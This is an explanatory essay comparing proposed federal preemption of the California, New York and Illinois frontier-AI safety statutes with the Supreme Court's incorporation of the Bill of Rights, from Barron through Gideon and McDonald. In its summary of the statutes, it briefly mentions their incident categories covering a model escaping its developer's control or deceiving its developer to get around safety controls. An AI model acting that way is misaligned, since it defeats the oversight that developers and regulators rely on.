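# Federal Preemption of State AI Safety Laws, Compared with the Incorporation of the Bill of Rights

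## Two ways federal law binds the states, and the state AI laws in question

In the United States, the binding safety rules for the most capable AI models come mainly from state governments. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute for the companies that train these models, with much the same core requirements. A large developer must publish its plan for preventing a catastrophe, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to a state office. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. From January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois statutes take effect, a developer that offers one model nationwide will have to comply with all three states' laws.

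Congress is now deciding whether to change this. It could replace the state laws with a single national rule, set a national minimum and let states require more, or leave the state laws alone, either permanently or until a federal law serves the same purpose. The choice depends partly on facts about AI, but also largely on an old American argument about what should happen to state law when the national government legislates on a subject that the states already regulate.

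Through incorporation, the Supreme Court has read the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause to apply to the states rights that originally limited only the federal government, such as freedom of speech. The Court did this one right at a time between 1897 and 2020, setting a national minimum that every state's law must meet. Some people now want Congress to set a similar minimum for AI.

### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

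Federal statutes bind the states through the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, treaties and the federal laws made under the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land", and it requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. When federal law displaces state law in this way, the state law is preempted. A preempted law may stay in the code books for years, but nobody can enforce it.

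Only valid federal law has this effect. Congress must act under a power the Constitution gives it, and it must make law, not merely policy. For a product that companies sell in every state, the power over interstate commerce is usually enough. A president's disapproval of a state statute does not displace it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a commentary on New York's AI statute, explains that the executive order President Trump issued against state AI laws in December 2025 does not itself preempt any state law. Challenging one would take further agency action or a court case.

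Courts recognize one express and three implied kinds of preemption.

Express preemption is the easiest kind to spot because Congress writes it into the statute. The hard part is usually deciding how far the clause reaches. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce their own laws on airlines' rates, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause covered advertisements about rates, so Texas could not use its consumer-protection law against misleading fare advertisements.

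Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Arizona made it a state crime for a noncitizen to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, which federal law already punished. The Supreme Court struck down the provision in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) because Congress had taken over the entire field of noncitizen registration.

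Impossibility preemption applies when no one could obey both state and federal law. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original. Patients harmed by a generic sued its makers under state law for not using a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers because they could not strengthen the warning as state law required while keeping the label identical to the original.

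Obstacle preemption is looser. It applies when a company could obey both laws, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. Massachusetts largely barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court held that the Massachusetts law was preempted because it took away bargaining power Congress had meant the president to have.

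A state law that is merely stricter than a federal one does not make it impossible to comply with both. A developer that reports an accident within a state's three-day deadline would also meet a federal deadline of fifteen days. If Congress passed an AI statute with no preemption clause, the dispute over the state laws would therefore mostly concern field and obstacle preemption, where judges have to infer what Congress wanted. This is one reason all sides care so much about the wording of an express clause.

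### Floor, ceiling and one-to-one preemption

A clause of that kind can displace a lot of state law or a little. A *floor* is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force. For example, an employer in a state whose minimum wage is higher than the federal one must pay the higher wage. A *ceiling* bars states from demanding more than the federal rule does. For example, a state may not require a nutrition label on packaged food that differs from the federal one.

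A *savings clause* is a provision in a federal statute that specifies which state laws remain in force. The minimum-wage floor depends on one in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Savings clauses also appear in statutes that otherwise preempt state law broadly. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would spare state laws of general applicability.

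*One-to-one preemption* lies between the floor and the ceiling. It displaces only the state duties for which the federal law supplies a working equivalent.

The deadline for reporting a serious AI incident shows how much these kinds of preemption differ in practice. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours, and California gives it 15 days. GAAIA would set 15 days nationally, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with the state laws. If Congress made that figure a floor, the 72-hour rules would stand, and a state that allowed 30 days would have to give way. If Congress made it a ceiling, New York and Illinois would have to give developers the full 15 days. Under one-to-one preemption, the result would depend on whether a report on day 15 is equivalent in practice to one on day 3, which is debatable. Illinois's requirement that developers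 hire an outside auditor is a clearer case, because a federal law without an audit requirement would leave it in place.

Congress can also displace state law without replacing it. A proposal to do this to state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### What the three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York followed with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, in an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).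 The final text omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so older descriptions of the act can mislead.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the newest and most demanding of the three. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the state Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he complained at the time that Congress should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

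| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
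| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Disclosure statement to the state | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
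| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duties that a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to New York | The whole Act, if the federal law also requires equivalent audits |

These laws define their terms in nearly identical words. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the laws' obligations fall on large frontier developers.

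The legislatures want these companies to prevent "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The statutes do not cover discrimination by hiring software, harm to children from chatbots or most other subjects of state AI law.

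A large developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its handling of risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary on internal use, every three months by default.

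None of the three legislatures decided how safe a model has to be. Each company picks its own thresholds and mitigations, and the laws bind it by requiring it to follow what it has written and by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could comply with SB 53 by writing a weak framework and following it exactly, and the only consequence would be embarrassment. New York's law requires slightly more on paper, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law asks how it "approaches" them. It is hard to say whether a court would give that difference any weight.

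The laws differ most visibly in their rules for reporting incidents. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a developer learns facts that give it good reason to believe a critical safety incident has happened. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by January 19. The New York report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Illinois report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

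The state laws define a critical safety incident more narrowly than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and it applies only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the definition in GAAIA, the federal draft, doesn't require actual harm but leaves out the deception category. Each definition would therefore cover some incidents that the other excludes, which makes it harder to decide whether the federal and state duties are equivalent.

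California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent such an employee from telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the statutes, a California employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Illinois instead added disclosures about violations of SB 315 to its general whistleblower law, which covers all employees.

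Only Illinois requires an outside audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasizes. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the developer can insist on security measures such as review on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, including how well the developer's internal controls work, but does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The independent verification organizations that GAAIA would license would have to judge that too.

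New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and to share the cost of administering the law. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York has opened its registration, and on November 17, 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

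The attorneys general enforce the larger penalties. In all three states, a smaller frontier developer, one with less than $500 million in revenue, must publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents. But the million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law without facing a fine under these clauses.

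### How far apart the three laws are

The three state laws are, at present, a fairly mild version of the patchwork that advocates of a national rule complain of. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national compliance standard, since developers deploy their models in these states and everywhere else. The statutes' texts mostly support that description. A company that wrote its framework to New York's level of detail, reported everything within 72 hours, ran California's whistleblower channel and hired Illinois's auditor would have met nearly every substantive demand in all three states, and none of the laws forbids what another requires. Duplication remains, because developers must make separate filings, pay two sets of fees, and answer to three attorneys general, who may interpret the same sentence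 differently.

These laws may become stricter. New York's new office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. One covers the designation of independent AI verification organizations. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered persons may not conduct audits that state law calls for. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills on the grounds that a California-specific regime could add to fragmentation. OpenAI supported both in a blog post, where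 it also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

Two of the three states have already acted to prevent a patchwork of local rules within their borders. California's SB 53 preempts any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois declares the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

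### The clauses on federal standards

California and New York accommodate federal rules more than the dispute over preemption suggests. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, even if it does not require reports to California. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting section, but violates California law if it breaches the federal standard. California could therefore penalize a developer for breaching a federal guideline that is otherwise voluntary. New York's provision is nearly the same, but the developer must send New York a copy of each report when it sends one to the federal authorities.

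Illinois's Act goes further. The state's agency *must* designate any federal law that meets the Act's conditions, and compliance with that law can then replace compliance with the entire Act. The conditions are stricter to match. The federal law must require incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress has not enacted such an audit requirement, so no federal law qualifies yet. GAAIA would require audits every six months, compared with once a year in Illinois, but its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be hard to call equivalent to Illinois's 72 hours. The conditions do not mention whistleblowers, so a federal law that protects them weakly might still qualify.

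In this voluntary form of one-to-one preemption, the state agrees to give way where an equivalent federal rule exists, and a state agency decides whether the rule is equivalent. But if Congress sets a ceiling, state duties above it are preempted whether or not officials in California, New York or Illinois consider the federal rule an adequate substitute. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, though the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without that provision.

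## How the Bill of Rights came to bind the states

The states ratified the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, in 1791. The first eight amendments guarantee particular rights, including free speech, jury trial and freedom from unreasonable searches. For most of the nineteenth century these guarantees applied only to the federal government. If a state censored a newspaper or took a house without paying for it, the owner had to rely on the state's own constitution and laws.

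One of the amendments James Madison proposed in 1789 would have barred the states from violating freedom of conscience, freedom of the press or the right to a jury in criminal cases. The House passed it, but the Senate dropped it.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833) that the Bill of Rights did not bind the states. John Barron owned a wharf in Baltimore's harbor. The city diverted several streams while building streets, and the streams deposited sand around the wharf until ships could no longer reach it. Barron sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Chief Justice John Marshall rejected the claim, writing that the amendments "contain no expression indicating an intention to apply them to the state governments" (quoted in Michigan State University's *Barron v. City of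 Baltimore*). The Court has never formally overruled that decision, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McDonald v. City of Chicago (2010)* (2019) points out. When the Court has since applied the Bill of Rights to the states, it has relied on a later amendment.

### The Fourteenth Amendment and the clause the Court closed off

The states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, three years after the Civil War, while Southern governments were disarming and abusing newly freed people. Its first section bars states from abridging "the privileges or immunities of citizens of the United States", depriving anyone "of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws.

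The Fourteenth Amendment's Privileges or Immunities Clause looks like the natural place for a list of basic rights. *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), which reviews the earlier cases at length, notes that the amendment's chief sponsors in Congress thought it would undo *Barron* and make the Bill of Rights binding on the states.

The Court read the clause far more narrowly in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873). Louisiana had given one company a monopoly on butchering animals in New Orleans, and other butchers sued. The Court held, five to four, that the clause protects only rights that owe their existence to the federal government, such as the right to travel to the seat of government and do business there. It left the states to protect older and more basic rights. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that the broader reading would transform relations between the states and the national government,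 and that Congress would have used much clearer words if it had wanted that. Justice Stephen Field wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the clause into "a vain and idle enactment". Most modern scholars agree with Field, though they disagree about what the clause covers.

*United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) arose from an attack on Easter Sunday 1873, when a band of armed white men killed dozens of Black people, many of them unarmed, in Colfax, Louisiana. Federal prosecutors indicted 97 men, tried nine, and convicted three of conspiring to deprive the victims of constitutional rights, including the rights to assemble and to bear arms. The Supreme Court threw out all the convictions. It reasoned that the right to bear arms did not depend on the Constitution for its existence, and that the Second Amendment only kept Congress from infringing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Application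 of the Bill of Rights to the States* (2024) explains that under the two decisions, the rights in the Bill of Rights could not be privileges of national citizenship because they were older than the Constitution. Oddly, this gave older and more basic rights a weaker claim to protection under the clause.

That left the Due Process Clause as the basis for applying the Bill of Rights to the states. The clause fits awkwardly because its text concerns procedure, while rights such as free speech are substantive. Justice Clarence Thomas made this objection in *McDonald* and would have revived the Privileges or Immunities Clause instead. The other four justices in the majority saw no need to reopen the question because decades of decisions rested on due process.

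### What any civilized system would require

The early due process cases mostly went against the person claiming the right. In *Hurtado v. California* (1884), the state had charged Joseph Hurtado with murder on a prosecutor's filing alone, without the grand jury indictment that the Fifth Amendment requires in federal cases. The Court held that due process did not require a grand jury. It reasoned in part that the Fifth Amendment lists the grand jury and due process separately, which would be redundant if due process already included the grand jury. The phrase "due process" presumably had the same meaning in the Fourteenth Amendment. Applied strictly, this argument would have kept every other right in the first eight amendments out of the Due Process Clause too.

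In *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad v. Chicago* (1897), the city had opened a street across a railroad's tracks, and a jury had set the compensation at one dollar. The Court held that due process requires a state to pay for the property it takes, a principle it attributed to "all temperate and civilized governments", but it upheld the one-dollar award. The case is usually counted as the first incorporation, though Justia's *Bill of Rights of the US Constitution* notes that the Court did not mention the Fifth Amendment's compensation clause.

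*Twining v. New Jersey* (1908) set out a theory of how rights in the Bill of Rights could bind the states. A trial judge had told jurors that they could draw an unfavorable inference from two bank officers' failure to testify. The Supreme Court accepted that some rights in the first eight amendments might also bind the states, but only if they were part of the idea of due process itself, and "not because those rights are enumerated in the first eight Amendments". The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination failed this test, partly because civilized countries outside the English common-law tradition did without it.

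In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court assumed that the Fourteenth Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press from the states, but it upheld the conviction of Benjamin Gitlow, a socialist, for publishing a revolutionary manifesto. In later decisions, the Court treated the assumption as settled law.

In *Palko v. Connecticut* (1937), Justice Benjamin Cardozo stated the era's best-known test for which rights bind the states. A jury had convicted Frank Palko of second-degree murder, which meant a life sentence. The state appealed, won a new trial, and obtained a first-degree conviction and a death sentence. Cardozo wrote that due process protects the rights that are of "the very essence of a scheme of ordered liberty". He included freedom of speech among these rights but not protection against this kind of second trial, and Connecticut executed Palko the following year.

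The justices worded the test differently from case to case, but in some of these opinions they were in effect asking whether one could imagine a civilized legal system without the right in question. This test was hard to pass, because France and Germany had respectable legal systems that lacked many of the American rules for criminal trials.

Even when the Court applied a right to the states, it did not always apply it in full. In *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), for example, the Court held the states to the core of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, but did not require them to follow the federal rule that kept illegally seized evidence out of court.

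### Three theories of the same clause

In *Adamson v. California* (1947), the justices argued most openly about how to decide which rights bind the states. As in *Twining*, the jury had heard comments on the defendant's silence, here from the prosecutor, and the defendant again lost, this time five to four. Two positions were well developed by then, and a third later grew out of them.

Justice Felix Frankfurter defended an approach called *fundamental fairness*, which holds that the Due Process Clause has its own meaning and is not shorthand for the Bill of Rights. A court asks whether what happened in a particular case offended basic standards of decency and justice. A state can therefore violate due process by doing something the Bill of Rights doesn't mention, or depart from the Bill of Rights without violating due process. This approach has the advantage of leaving states free to design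 their own procedures, but nobody can predict what a majority of nine judges will find unfair.

Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent for *total incorporation*, the theory that the Fourteenth Amendment applies all of the first eight amendments to the states. He relied on speeches by the amendment's sponsors and on the concern that judges have more room to enforce their personal preferences when they aren't bound by a written list. Critics disputed his history and pointed out that total incorporation would force the states to use grand juries and to offer a jury in every civil suit over more than twenty dollars, as the Seventh Amendment requires of federal courts.

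The Court has never adopted Black's theory, although it had more support than its reputation suggests. Frankfurter wrote in *Adamson* that only one of the 43 justices who had previously considered the amendment's scope held this view, and he called that justice an eccentric exception. Justice William O. Douglas, concurring in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), counted ten justices who had held it since 1868, including Black and himself, though the ten had never all served at the same time.

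*Selective incorporation*, the approach that prevailed in the 1960s, combines parts of both views. Like Frankfurter, the Court asks whether a right is fundamental, taking each right separately. If it is, the right binds the states with all the detail it has in federal court, as Black wanted. Justice William Brennan was the main advocate of this approach on the Court. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who held Frankfurter's view after Frankfurter retired, objected in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968) that the majority had taken the convenience of Black's position without the logic that supported it. The objection has some force. If due process is about fundamental fairness, it isn't obvious why states should have to follow every technical rule that federal courts have attached to a right. And if the Fourteenth Amendment instead refers to the Bill of Rights, the Court has no obvious reason to leave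 any of it out.

The dispute became less urgent because the Court was applying most of the Bill of Rights to the states through selective incorporation. For that reason, Black himself was content to support this approach as a second best.

### What the American system requires

*Malloy v. Hogan* (1964) was one of two decisions in the 1960s that established the modern doctrine. Connecticut had jailed William Malloy for refusing to answer questions in a gambling inquiry. The Court held, five to four, that the privilege against self-incrimination binds the states, and overruled *Twining* and *Adamson*. It also rejected the idea that states need to observe only a "watered-down, subjective version" of a federal right, so an incorporated right would have the same content in state and federal courts.

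*Duncan* changed the test for deciding which rights bind the states. Gary Duncan, a Black 19-year-old, had received a 60-day sentence in Louisiana for allegedly slapping a white boy on the elbow. The crime carried up to two years in prison, but Louisiana did not offer a jury trial for it. Under the old test he would probably have lost, because a fair criminal system without juries is easy to imagine, and many countries have one. The Court instead considered whether the right was fundamental to the *American* scheme of justice. It concluded that the right to a jury was, because the states' criminal systems had grown up around the jury and every state used juries for its most serious crimes.

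The new test is much easier to pass because it treats a right's inclusion in the Bill of Rights as some evidence that Americans consider it fundamental, which *Twining* did not. By 1969 the Court had overruled *Palko* as well.

In *McDonald*, Chicago tried to revive the old test. The city had effectively banned handguns since 1982, and Otis McDonald wanted one at home after several burglaries. Chicago argued that England, Canada, Japan and other civilized countries ban or tightly restrict handguns, so a right to own one could not be essential to due process. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument and held, five to four, that the Second Amendment binds the states. Justice Samuel Alito remarked that if the American rules on juries, self-incrimination and counsel were necessary attributes of civilization, the United States would be the only civilized country in the world. The majority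 relied instead on American history, including the constitutions of 22 of the 37 states, which protected the right to bear arms in 1868.

Chicago also argued that people disagree about whether guns in the home increase or reduce deaths, and that cities should be free to try different policies. Alito answered that many rights of criminal defendants also have disputed effects on public safety, and that incorporation always restricts local experiments. Only four justices joined that part of the opinion, but it is still the frankest acknowledgment in these cases of incorporation's drawbacks.

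The two most recent incorporations were less contentious. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the state had tried to keep a $42,000 Land Rover it seized from Tyson Timbs after a small drug sale, although the maximum fine for the crime was $10,000. All nine justices agreed that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines binds the states. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court required state juries to be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime.

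### The guarantees that still do not bind the states

The Congressional Research Service goes through the first eight amendments clause by clause and lists 23 provisions that the Court has incorporated. These are the ones it has not, leaving aside the Fifth Amendment's own due process clause, which the Fourteenth Amendment duplicates:

| Guarantee | Amendment | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| No quartering of soldiers in private homes | Third | The Supreme Court has never ruled; a federal appeals court applied it to a state in 1982 |
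| Indictment by a grand jury | Fifth | The Court refused in 1884 |
| A criminal jury from the area where the crime took place | Sixth | The Court has never ruled; two federal appeals courts have refused |
| A jury in civil cases | Seventh | The Court refused in 1876 and again in 1916 |
| Limits on a court's power to re-examine a jury's findings of fact | Seventh | The Court assumed in 1870 that it does not apply |

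The Ninth and Tenth Amendments are not candidates, because they do not list particular rights.

Law professor Suja Thomas's *Nonincorporation* (2012), written after *McDonald*, lists three rights that the Court had considered and refused to apply to the states: the grand jury, the civil jury and the unanimous criminal jury. The Court later applied the last of these to the states in *Ramos*.

The Court may next incorporate the right to a civil jury. In *Thomas v. Humboldt County*, Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025) agreed that the Court should not hear the case, but wrote that the 1916 decision not to apply the right to the states "warrants a second look". He cited an estimate that perhaps 97 percent of Americans in 1868 lived in states that guaranteed a civil jury. By that measure, the right had wider support at the time than the right to bear arms, which the Court has incorporated. A federal agency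 that accuses someone of fraud and seeks a civil penalty has to prove its case to a jury, but because the civil jury right does not bind the states, state and local agencies sometimes claim that they do not have to.

It is hard to find a principle that explains this list. Whether a right binds the states has depended a good deal on when somebody brought a case about it. The Court considered the right to a grand jury in 1884, under a test that almost no right could pass, and has not revisited the question. Gary Duncan's claim to a jury trial reached the Court in 1968.

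### One right from start to finish: a lawyer for those who cannot pay

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused in a criminal case the right to "the Assistance of Counsel". By 1938 the Court had read this to mean that federal courts must provide a lawyer to a defendant who cannot afford one. It took three decisions to settle whether state courts must do the same.

In *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of young Black men accused of raping two white girls near Scottsboro, Alabama. The trials began within a week of the indictment. The judge had appointed all the members of the local bar to help, so no particular lawyer was responsible for preparing a defense, and juries sentenced the defendants to death. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions by seven votes to two. Under *Hurtado*'s reasoning, due process did not include the right to counsel, because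 the Sixth Amendment's express mention of counsel would then be superfluous. The Court answered that this rule of interpretation must sometimes yield to stronger considerations, and that the right to counsel was fundamental.

But the holding was narrow. A state had to appoint a lawyer when the defendant faced the death penalty, could not afford one, and could not conduct a defense because of ignorance, illiteracy or a similar handicap. Justice George Sutherland noted that every state, including Alabama, already required appointed counsel in capital cases.

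Ten years later, the Court declined to go further. Smith Betts, an unemployed man in Maryland, asked for a lawyer at his robbery trial. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the judge told him that Carroll County appointed lawyers for poor defendants only in murder and rape cases. Betts questioned the witnesses himself, presented an alibi, and was sentenced to eight years in prison. The Court upheld the conviction six to three, with Black among the dissenters.

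Justice Owen Roberts surveyed the laws of the colonies and the states and concluded that most had never treated appointed counsel as a fundamental right. Due process therefore required a lawyer only when all the facts together made a trial without one "shocking to the universal sense of justice". The ruling was a clear example of Frankfurter's fundamental fairness approach.

Roberts took the variety in state law as a sign that the people of each state regarded the appointment of lawyers as a matter of policy. Another judge might have seen a consensus forming in the same survey and reached the opposite result. At least thirty states regularly appointed lawyers in felony cases in 1942, according to the law-review article *Gideon v. Wainwright*.

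The rule in *Betts* worked badly. Whether a defendant needed a lawyer could depend on age, education, mental illness, the complexity of the charge or the judge's behavior, and the Court never said how much weight each factor carried. In 1947 it reversed the conviction of a defendant who had been 17 and had no lawyer, but let stand the conviction of one who had been 16. Lawyers who wanted the rule gone collected 139 state decisions applying it, only 15 of which found that the defendant should have had counsel. In 1961, Pennsylvania's highest court denied relief to a man whom a jury had convicted at 18 without a lawyer, and whose IQ a clinic had measured at 59.

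The rule also intruded on the states it was supposed to respect, because federal judges had to review individual state trials, often many years later, to decide whether each one had been shockingly unfair. In a study of 35 cases in which state prisoners won release in federal court, the lack of a lawyer was the reason in roughly half. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that Michigan had unlawfully denied counsel to a man who had by then served 19 years.

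Florida charged Clarence Gideon with breaking into a poolroom, a felony under state law. The judge refused him a lawyer because Florida provided them only in capital cases, so Gideon defended himself, "about as well as could be expected from a layman", as the U.S. Supreme Court later put it. He received the maximum sentence of five years and sent the Court a handwritten petition from prison. The justices appointed Abe Fortas, a prominent Washington lawyer, to represent him and asked both sides to address whether the Court should reconsider *Betts*.

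By then most states were already doing more than the Court required. Gideon's lawyers counted 37 states that required appointed counsel for poor defendants in all felony cases, and another eight where judges generally provided it when asked. The remaining five were Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, North Carolina and South Carolina, and even there some counties provided lawyers.

Florida's attorney general wrote to the other states asking for their support. The law professor Bruce Green (2013), in *Gideon's Amici*, tells how this backfired. Some attorneys general were sympathetic, including a few from states that already provided counsel but disliked the idea of a federal command. Walter Mondale of Minnesota, later vice president, replied that paying for these lawyers was "cheap—very cheap—at the price", and shared his letter with Edward McCormack of Massachusetts. The two recruited others,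 and the result was a brief from 22 states asking the Court to overrule *Betts*:

- Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Iowa
- Kentucky, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri and Nevada
- North Dakota, Ohio, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Washington and West Virginia

Green says the brief mistakenly left out a twenty-third state, New Jersey, though the official report of the case lists only the 22. Oregon also filed its own brief about its experience with appointed counsel. Alabama filed the only state brief supporting Florida, and North Carolina joined it.

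The states divided almost exactly according to their existing practice. All 22 states already provided lawyers in felony cases, 19 by rule and three by custom, so a national requirement would cost them little. Florida and its two supporters were among the five states that did not.

Alabama's brief deserves serious attention because its arguments come up whenever the national government sets a minimum. Alabama relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the national government. It argued that a lawyer for the poor was a public benefit like medical care or housing, which voters and legislatures should provide when they judged it right and could afford it. It added that rural counties might not have enough money or lawyers. It also claimed that defendants without lawyers often did better because prosecutors went easy on them to avoid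 annoying the jury. That is hard to believe, given how many defendants with money hire lawyers.

Fortas argued in his brief for Gideon that a national rule would still leave the states plenty to decide. They could set up public defenders, assign private lawyers or support charitable legal aid offices, as long as every defendant facing a serious charge had a lawyer. In discussions of AI legislation, people now call this kind of national minimum a floor.

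The Court ruled unanimously for Gideon on March 18, 1963, in an opinion by Black, who had dissented in *Betts*. He kept the *Betts* test, under which a guarantee binds the states if it is fundamental and essential to a fair trial, but rejected the conclusion that the right to counsel failed it. He wrote that *Betts* had departed from precedent, because *Powell* had already called that right fundamental. He also pointed out that governments hire lawyers to prosecute and defendants with money hire lawyers to defend them, which suggests that both consider lawyers necessary. Counsel might not be considered essential to a fair trial in some countries, he wrote, "but it is in ours". That reasoning anticipated the test the Court adopted in *Duncan* five years later. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial and was acquitted.

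It is unclear how much the states' brief mattered. Black mentioned it near the end of the opinion and agreed with it that *Betts* was already an anachronism when the Court decided it. But before any state had filed, the justices had asked whether to reconsider *Betts*, and several of them had said in print that they wanted it overruled. The brief probably made an expected decision easier to defend.

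### How the change came about

The justices decided which rights would bind the states, and Congress had little role after proposing the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court could rule only on the right that a litigant had raised, whereas a legislature can cover a whole subject in one statute, set a starting date, and amend the statute the next year. Neither Congress nor a state could change the Court's rulings by ordinary legislation.

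Incorporation was also slow and uneven. Of the 23 provisions on the Congressional Research Service's list, the Court incorporated the first in 1897 and the next in 1925. It incorporated twelve between 1961 and 1971, if the right to counsel is dated to *Gideon*. It then incorporated no others until *McDonald*, 39 years later.

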